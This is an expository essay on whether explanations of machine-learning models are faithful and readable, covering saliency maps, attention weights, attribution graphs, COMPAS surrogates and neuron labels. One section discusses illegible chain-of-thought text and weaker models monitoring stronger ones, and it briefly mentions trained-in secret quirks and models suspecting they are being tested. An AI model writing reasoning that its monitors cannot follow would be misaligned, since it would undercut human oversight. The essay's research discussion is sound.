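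Their remedy is to reverse the order. The predictor answers from the full text, the selector then picks words that support the answer, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. A reader can then correctly take the highlight as supporting evidence for a decision already made. But the highlight may not name the cause of that decision. "Disappointed" might well pass the check, and the reader would still not learn about "Iran".

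Rizzo and colleagues divide an explanation into evidence, such as a list of selected words, and an interpretation of what that evidence did in the model. In this case, the evidence is accurate but the interpretation is wrong. A prediction test could expose the error, since a reader who attributes the classifier's answer to "disappointed" will expect the same answer about a film on Hawaii.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

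A reader who can predict what a model will do may still be bad at using it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) provides the best-known evidence, from four experiments with 3,800 online participants. The paper argues that people's behavior, rather than designers' intuitions, should determine what counts as interpretable.

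Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. For some, the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Within each group, half saw the model's formula and half saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed, and the two models gave the same rounded prices for nearly all of them. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the experimenters presented the model.

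The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those with a model first guessed its prediction, then saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. The table covers ten ordinary apartments.

| What participants saw | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average gap between their own estimate and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
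| Two features, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight features, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

The short visible formula made the model much easier to predict, but people who saw the long one predicted it least accurately of all. Yet people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people given the eight-feature black box, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

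The more surprising result came from an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they priced it far too high. Participants who could see the formula, including the $350,000, stayed closer to that price than participants who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same results.

In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices of all the apartments before they saw the model, and the harm from seeing the formula did not appear. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had earlier distracted people from the strange layout. Another possible cause of the earlier harm was that people had just predicted the model's high price and stayed close to it when they gave their own.

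The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and warned half of the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model when they weren't warned, but not significantly worse when they were. Guessing therefore can't fully explain the effect, and distraction seems the more likely cause.

The participants were laypeople using one kind of model for one task, and doctors or loan officers might behave differently. (Experiments on clinicians and on misplaced trust are relevant to whether human oversight works.) The paper also gives a counterexample to any general case against transparency. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms. The formula helped them find the model's weakness but hindered the participants,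 who had a different task and a screen full of other numbers.

### Predicting what a language model will do

A language model can't be written as a short formula, so researchers give the reader a description of its activations instead. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such descriptions improve predictions. They built CHIVE, a system that searches a language model's responses for unexpected behavior and then edits the prompt to find the cause.

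Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggested the wrong range. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses.

Each experiment becomes a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the labels clear, Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because each comes from an edit that CHIVE's investigator chose to try.

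The readers in this test were language models. Each saw the original conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. Some could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations; an NLA, which describes activations in free text; and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into features with short labels. Each score below, based on 1,294 claims about Gemma, is the chance that the reader rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

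| What the reader had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the readers, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, but this brought no improvement either.

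The tools did influence the readers. With the NLA, Claude's accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, because the descriptions tended to make it think that an edit wouldn't matter. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but Claude consulted one that said the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the true claims.

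A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a readable description. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default eliminated the behavior. But the NLA's text was about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the reader wrongly concluded that the default was irrelevant. The text may still have described the activations accurately, since Gemma could have represented xQc as a celebrity while copying the name from the default.

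The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a secret quirk into a model and asked an investigator to find it. Such a quirk often shows up in the activations as something out of place. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt, and the reader has to work out which part mattered.

CHIVE is only a stand-in for the questions people most want these tools to answer, such as whether a model secretly suspected that it was being tested. Anyone who can run Gemma can check CHIVE's answers by making the edit and seeing what happens. The highest possible score is also unclear, because some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment. Still, Karvonen and colleagues are right to treat the result as a bad sign for the harder questions, where nobody can check the answer.

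They also trained models to write explanations of their own behavior and gave these to other models to help them predict that behavior. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones. Many of the explanations' predictions were confident and specific but often wrong, and the strong readers would presumably have done better by trusting their own judgment.

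## Faithful explanations that people cannot follow

An accurate account of a model can be unreadable because it is too long, relies on concepts the reader doesn't have, or contains garbled text. Shortening it helps with the first problem but does little for the other two.

### Too large to read

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Around almost any input, such a network is exactly linear. Here is a tiny one with two inputs:

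y = 2 relu(x1 − x2) − relu(x2 − 1)

At x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, the first unit receives 3 and passes it on. The second receives −1 and outputs zero. Near this point, then, the network is just

y = 2x1 − 2x2

and its output is 6. Unlike LIME's linear models, this formula is not an approximation. It gives the exact output for every input where x1 is above x2 and x2 is below 1. Raising x2 to 2 switches on the second unit, and the formula becomes 2x1 − 3x2 + 1. The output there is 1, while the old formula would give 2.

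The same thing happens in a deep network. Once we know which units are on for an input, every layer only multiplies and adds, so all the layers together collapse into one linear formula. It stays exact until a change in the input switches some unit on or off. (The only exceptions are inputs that put a unit exactly at its switching point, where two formulas meet.)

A perfectly faithful formula for any single output is always available, and for a network with two units it is also a good explanation. But for a network that classifies photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the formula has 150,528 coefficients, one for the red, green and blue value of each pixel. If the network has 5,000 units, up to 5,000 conditions determine where the formula holds, and each may involve every pixel. All of this covers only one photograph and its close neighbors. Each combination of units being on or off has its own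 formula. Two units have four combinations, but a thousand have 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. Many of those combinations never occur, but the rest still have too many formulas for anyone to read.

Attribution graphs are an attempt to cut a complete account down to a readable size for language models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their introductory example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out "Texas" on the way or has simply memorized the answer. They built the graph in five steps:

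1. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for them with 30 million "features". Only about 235 features are active on an average word or word fragment. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.
2. The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt they add "error nodes", which make up the difference between its numbers and the real ones. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words. With these corrections, the substitute's output on that prompt exactly matches the model's.
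3. Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, much as fixing the on-off pattern does in a ReLU network. Each effect becomes an arrow with a number on it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows.
4. They prune the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behavior explained by 20%.
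5. They group related features by hand into boxes with names such as "Texas".

In the diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the two paths together promote "Austin". The diagram also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to dismiss the diagram as an explanation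 fitted to the results.

"Dallas, Texas, Austin" is easy to follow, but it heavily simplifies the graph. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared several levels of pruning using a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features the graph still shows. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27, which is few enough that a patient person might read the graph.

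The error nodes are a different kind of gap, because they influence other nodes but nothing in the graph influences them, and nobody can say what they represent. When a user asked for malware in jumbled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse. The graphs also don't show how the attention patterns arose. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph links that choice to features on option B but leaves out the most interesting step, how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

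Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from the successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), regard the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, but object that it doesn't scale because each graph takes a great deal of human effort. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let anyone generate such graphs for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), but a person still has to read them.

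The full graph isn't perfectly faithful either. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the substitute and made the same changes in the real model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Even a reader who understood every arrow would therefore learn some things that are true only of the substitute.

### Concepts the reader doesn't have

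Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network small enough that size was not the main obstacle to understanding it. The network added whole numbers modulo 113, which means that sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized these first and got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. It had therefore learned a general method, but its weights did not look like any method for addition that people are taught.

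The first clue was that everything inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. From this, Nanda and colleagues worked out the following procedure for adding a and b:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine.
2. Combine the two angles with trigonometric identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
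3. For each possible answer c from 0 to 112, compute the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. If c is right, the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, the highest value it can have.
4. Do this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the results and choose the c with the highest total.

A single frequency would not reliably identify the right answer. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37 and the wrong answer 45 is eight steps away. At frequency 14, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so 45 scores 0.998, barely below the 1 that 37 scores. At frequency 35, however, 45 scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, 45 totals about 1.4 and 37 totals 5.

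The evidence that the network does this is unusually good. A weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with simple wave formulas, the network's accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved them.

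This account is nearly complete, and it fits on half a page with little loss of accuracy. Understanding the network required the idea of treating numbers as rotations, and a reader who has never learned trigonometry still can't follow the result. Nanda and colleagues also warn that the analysis took significant manual effort, for a tiny network that does one simple task.

Multiplication is an even clearer case. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime looked messy because researchers had applied the same kind of wave analysis to them using waves suited to addition. The researchers had found every frequency in use at once, which suggested that the networks had learned some less interpretable algorithm.

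Multiplication becomes addition when every number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7.) When the researchers sorted the numbers by exponent and looked for waves again, they found a few clean frequencies, with separate groups of neurons for each. The network was adding exponents much as the other network adds numbers.

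A network that looks tangled may therefore be tangled, or it may have a short description that nobody has found. We probably can't tell which from the failure of a particular analysis. Even a good description of one network may not apply to similar ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for what networks trained on modular addition have in common, but it cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

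Readers can also mislabel a feature without noticing. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5, while another estimates the total at around 92. When Ameisen and colleagues checked what each feature did on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that they had made numerous mistakes when labeling features from example texts alone. For example, they had labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5", which is also true of 7 + 8, when the feature detects "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expected labels to be much less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as the subtle differences among a model's refusals.

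In these arithmetic examples, the missing concept was already in a mathematics textbook. With AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, the concept may be new to everyone. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find such concepts and teach them to people. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that might represent a concept, and kept those that seemed absent from human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. The final version of the study appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*.

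Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, and attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, although they did not pick up every concept.

This result is encouraging because a direction in a list of activations is nearly unreadable, and a few examples were enough to turn it into something people could use. But the four people who learned from the examples were among the best chess players in the world, and four is too few to show how often such teaching works. Their better scores also don't establish that they learned the idea AlphaZero uses. They may have found their own rule of thumb that happens to suit the same positions.

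The gap may widen in a network's deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper ones. They conclude that the deeper layers drift toward alien representations. They may be right, but the multiplication networks also looked alien when researchers used the wrong tool.

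### Text that is hard to decode

A language model's reasoning can be unreadable even though it consists of words. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and what they have written so far is part of the input for what they write next. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing requires the chain of thought to make sense to a person. Natural language autoencoders have the same problem, and their developers need to add a penalty to keep the text readable.

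The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem in 2025 with R1-Zero, a model it trained mainly by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. The reasoning became easier to read, but DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports that the reward slightly reduced performance.

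That is a real but small drawback, and it doesn't show that the mixture of languages had served any sophisticated purpose. Mixed languages are also a fairly mild form of illegibility, since a reader who knows both can follow the text.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported long passages of apparent gibberish in R1's reasoning. GPT-4o scored R1's reasoning on hard science questions, giving higher scores to less legible text, and R1 averaged 4.3.

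The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, suspected that the company hosting R1 for the experiment had set it up badly. nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using a different host for R1, with the same 100 questions and three attempts at each.

| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
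| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Most of the gibberish disappeared, and the answers improved. In the original data, 71% of the responses that scored 7 or more led to wrong answers. On the questions where the original reasoning was least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48% with the new host. The gibberish probably occurred because the first host was running a damaged copy of R1.

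Jose found this convincing and conceded that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. But the rerun doesn't show that illegible text is always useless. Jose had also made models answer from only the legible parts of their reasoning, and their accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the illegible parts contributed something, but it's unclear what, because deleting them also left the models with less text to work from. Jose also generated 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right.

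Jose also pointed out that gibberish could help a model and still be worse than clear reasoning. Nostalgebraist agreed, saying the claim was only that the gibberish was no better than legible reasoning. Nobody in that exchange had tested whether R1 would do worse if it stopped writing when the gibberish began. So there is some evidence that models use text people can't read, but little that making it unreadable helps them.

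OpenAI's model o3 is another well-known case. It wrote phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about chains of thought, one reader argues that this was not a more efficient code, since an efficient code would hardly repeat the same word several times in a row. On this view, o3's language drifted because nothing in its training rewarded it for writing like a person. The repetition is good evidence against efficiency, but some of the other odd words may still have acquired a use.

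Legibility also depends on the reader, which may be a machine. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) proposes judging a reasoning model partly by whether weaker models can use what it writes. Developers often rely on a weaker model to monitor a stronger one, so a chain of thought that only the stronger model can follow is of little use for monitoring. Testing whether weaker models can use the text is more practical than asking a grader whether it looks odd. Jose mentions feedback that GPT-4o had given poor scores to some reasoning that was legible but difficult.

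### Is an unreadable account an explanation at all?

An account that nobody understands is arguably not an explanation. Lacave and Díez define explaining as making something understood, and by that definition most of the accounts above were not explanations until somebody found a better way to present them.

The objection is convincing for raw weights. A list of a network's weights is the network itself, written down, so it isn't really an account of the network. If the list counted as an explanation, every model would already have one.

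An attribution graph with 300 nodes describes how much certain features influence others, and researchers can prove that description wrong by experimenting on the model. So it makes sense to ask whether the graph is faithful even if nobody can take in all of it, and a program can do much of the checking.

People can also use part of an explanation without understanding the rest. Suppose the bank replaced its network with one made of 5,000 ReLU units. An applicant could never read the exact linear formula and all its conditions, but a program could look up the coefficient for debt and report how much a slightly larger debt would lower the score. The postcode flag is harder to handle this way, because changing it from 1 to 0 is a large change that might switch some units on or off, and then the formula would no longer apply. It would be safer to run the network again with the flag set to 0.

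The modular addition network is another problem for the objection. It added by rotation before Nanda and colleagues discovered this, and it would still do so if nobody understood the trigonometry. We could reserve the word "explanation" for accounts that somebody has understood, but then we would need another word for what the researchers were looking for.

Still, the objection is right about what the bank owes the applicant. A list of 5,000 conditions would be no more useful to the applicant than a list of weights. Ameisen and colleagues mention that it may someday be enough for AI systems, rather than people, to understand a model's features. The applicant would then have to rely on an AI system's description of the graph, which they could check no more easily than they could read the graph itself.

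## Readable explanations that are false of the model

Readers know when they can't follow an explanation, but they usually can't tell that a clear explanation is false just by reading it. Clear but false explanations have several causes, and a test that detects those with one cause may miss those with another.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

The simplest heat map for an image classifier is the gradient. It shows, for each pixel, how fast the classifier's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, so researchers invented cleaner versions. One of them, guided backpropagation, computes the gradient backward through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU unit. The resulting maps often trace the outlines in the photograph.

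Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. They replaced the weights in a trained network's top layer with random numbers and redrew the map, then did the same to each lower layer in turn until no trained weights remained. In a second test, they trained a new network on images whose labels had been shuffled. That network memorized its training set but could only guess on new images. If a heat map for CT scans looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

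Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. In the first test, guided backpropagation showed no change, no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative scores within it were scrambled.

The outline remains visible even if the weights are random because gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0, so the map is blank everywhere except on the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps.

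*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains little besides one object, a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the original kind of test and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomization. These results are compatible, because a method can pick the relevant object when there is a choice and still take most of the detail in its map from the picture.

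Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new classifier, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that they highlight the regions the model uses. But a map that colored pixels by an arbitrary function of the weights would change too. Passing the test therefore shows only that a map depends on the weights, although failing it is strong evidence that the map is unfaithful.

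A map can also depend on the network and still say little about the answer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a husky with two maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't get to make this comparison. (People can also manipulate explanations on purpose, as several published attacks on heat maps have shown.)

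### The dispute over attention weights

The model computes attention weights as it produces an answer, but researchers disagree about whether those weights identify the words that caused the answer.

The networks in question read a text in both directions and produce a list of numbers, h, for each word. The attention component gives each word a weight, α, and the weights add up to 1. The network then computes the average

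α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃ + …

and bases its answer on the result. It is tempting to conclude that the words with the largest weights decided the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explained a model's output, it should rank words much as other measures of importance do. They compared it with gradients and with how much the output changed when each word was left out, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation with gradients was 0.37 on movie reviews and only about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. For a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, it was about 0.65 on both. This suggests that the mixing of words is part of the problem, since by the time a network has read the whole review, its numbers for "was" may contain information about "waste".

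Jain and Wallace also argued that different attention weights should lead to different answers. One review in their data included the phrase "what a waste of time", and the network gave it a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative. Its attention fell heavily on "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" instead and produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" could hardly both be the main reason for the score, so a heat map of either set of weights would be misleading.

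Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each review, while a real network computes its weights with a component trained alongside the rest. Nobody had shown that any network would produce the alternatives. The average review also had 179 words, so many different sets of weights could be expected to produce the same score. Some tasks did not need attention at all. Giving every word equal weight barely reduced performance at sorting news stories by topic, so changing the weights there could prove little.

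Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks that gave nearly the same answers with different attention, though the differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the new attention weights were as meaningful as the old ones, they passed both to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. The table gives the simpler network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

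| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | Movie sentences | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the trained alternative | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights were clearly more useful than the alternatives on every task except anemia, so they are not arbitrary. But Wiegreffe and Pinter describe them as a measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model, which is a weakness in an explanation of a model. The weights could mark the words that matter for diagnosing diabetes without marking the ones this network relied on. The alternative networks also show that a network can answer well even when its attention is a poor guide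 to the task.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone should use attention to rank input words when other methods exist for that purpose. This seems the most practical response to the debate over attention. *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon. Neither side's 2019 experiments used transformers, the networks behind current language models, which have many attention components in successive layers. A large attention weight is best treated as a guess about which word mattered, and a researcher can check that guess by changing the word.

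### A substitute mistaken for the model

A surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Northpointe, which sells it, keeps the calculation secret.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by the news organization ProPublica in 2016, describes a logistic regression fitted to 6,172 COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. The regression estimated a defendant's chance of a medium or high score from their race, age, sex, number of prior offenses, type of charge, and whether they reoffended within two years. Being black added 0.477 to the log-odds of such a score.

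For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offenses and no new offense, the total is −1.526, which corresponds to a probability of 17.9%. For an otherwise identical black man, it is −1.526 + 0.477 = −1.049, or 25.9%. The second probability is 1.45 times the first, and ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

Rudin objects that ProPublica treated this regression as an explanation of COMPAS. A surrogate that uses race could imitate a program that uses only age and criminal history, because both are correlated with race. "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" might then fit the program's predictions but misdescribe how it makes them. A group of criminologists also criticized the analysis in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluding that it had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

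Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out part of the real COMPAS formula. According to Northpointe's documentation, the score changes linearly with age. They plotted defendants' raw scores against their ages and looked at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. These points formed a curve instead of the straight line the documentation implies. The general score fell by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. After subtracting this curve from the scores, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

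Rudin and colleagues also said that ProPublica's result was invalid because it assumed a straight-line effect of age. But the regression ProPublica published uses three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) rather than a straight line. The bands are still crude. Rudin and colleagues' own formula gives an age term of −1.64 at 26 and −2.37 at 44, but the regression treats both ages alike. If the black defendants in the middle band were younger on average than the white ones, some of the effect of age would show up as an effect of race.

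The reconstruction is also incomplete, because Rudin and colleagues lacked all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses.

ProPublica can fairly reply that it was describing a disparity, not a mechanism. Its original article stated that race is not one of the questions on the COMPAS form. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, which answers the company and not Rudin, ProPublica says it was looking for a possible relationship between race and high scores. Its most quoted finding doesn't need the regression, because it is a count of COMPAS's outputs and holds whatever formula produced them. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

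Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would resolve most of the disagreement about the regression. ProPublica had evidence for a claim about COMPAS's outputs, that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar records, but the regression couldn't establish that the program raised their scores because they were black.

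Nobody outside the company can settle the second claim, because even the list of inputs is unclear. Rudin and colleagues describe COMPAS as based on 137 variables, but the company, now called equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them are not used to predict risk. Later research on the same data often examines something other than how COMPAS calculates a score. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), for example, tests whether people of different races with the same risk score reoffend at different rates. It found no disparity in the short term but a significant one over a longer period, especially among people with low scores.

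### Labels that fit only some of the data

To find out what a neuron does, researchers often look for something in common among the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show how easily this can go wrong in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google. For a given neuron, they read the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

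Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences it responded to most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Any of these descriptions would have seemed a convincing label for the neuron to someone who had looked at only one collection.

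Neuron 221 was not unusual. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Two people examined groups of sentences without knowing whether the sentences were those that most strongly activated a neuron or had been chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups from neurons and 14% of the groups of randomly chosen sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the groups from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons.

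Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Sentences about similar things have similar activations, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction, even a random one, are likely to come from the same cluster and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so a different cluster lies furthest along the same direction in another collection.

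Some patterns did hold across a range of neuron activation. The word "quick", for instance, became steadily rarer as neuron 275 became more active on the Quora questions. But such trends often did not hold across different collections of text. The frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27% of the neuron-word pairs tested in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7% in both. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several collections.

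Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to find cleaner units than neurons, called features, and now usually have a language model label them. To score a label, they give a language model the label and ask it which words in a new set of texts activate the feature. This tests how well the label predicts the feature's activity, but as Šekrst and Geld point out, it doesn't show whether the label describes what the feature represents or something correlated with it.

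In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on language models after replacing all their weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of these models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the labels scored about as well as labels for the trained models. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared in the input to the original trained models, and the scores fell to near chance.

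That control suggests that the readable features came from the input words. A network with fixed random weights still receives the same word as the same list of numbers, and its random layers preserve much of that structure, so many of the features responded to only one word or a few. A label such as "the word 'river'" could be perfectly accurate for such a feature, but it would be wrong to conclude that training had put a concept there.

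Heap and colleagues did find that in trained models, but not in random ones, sparse autoencoder features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The label scores did not reflect this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, later randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. Each feature in an autoencoder has a direction in the space of activations. Working with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, they started these directions at random and let training turn them by no more than about 37 degrees. Labels for the resulting features were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for features trained normally.

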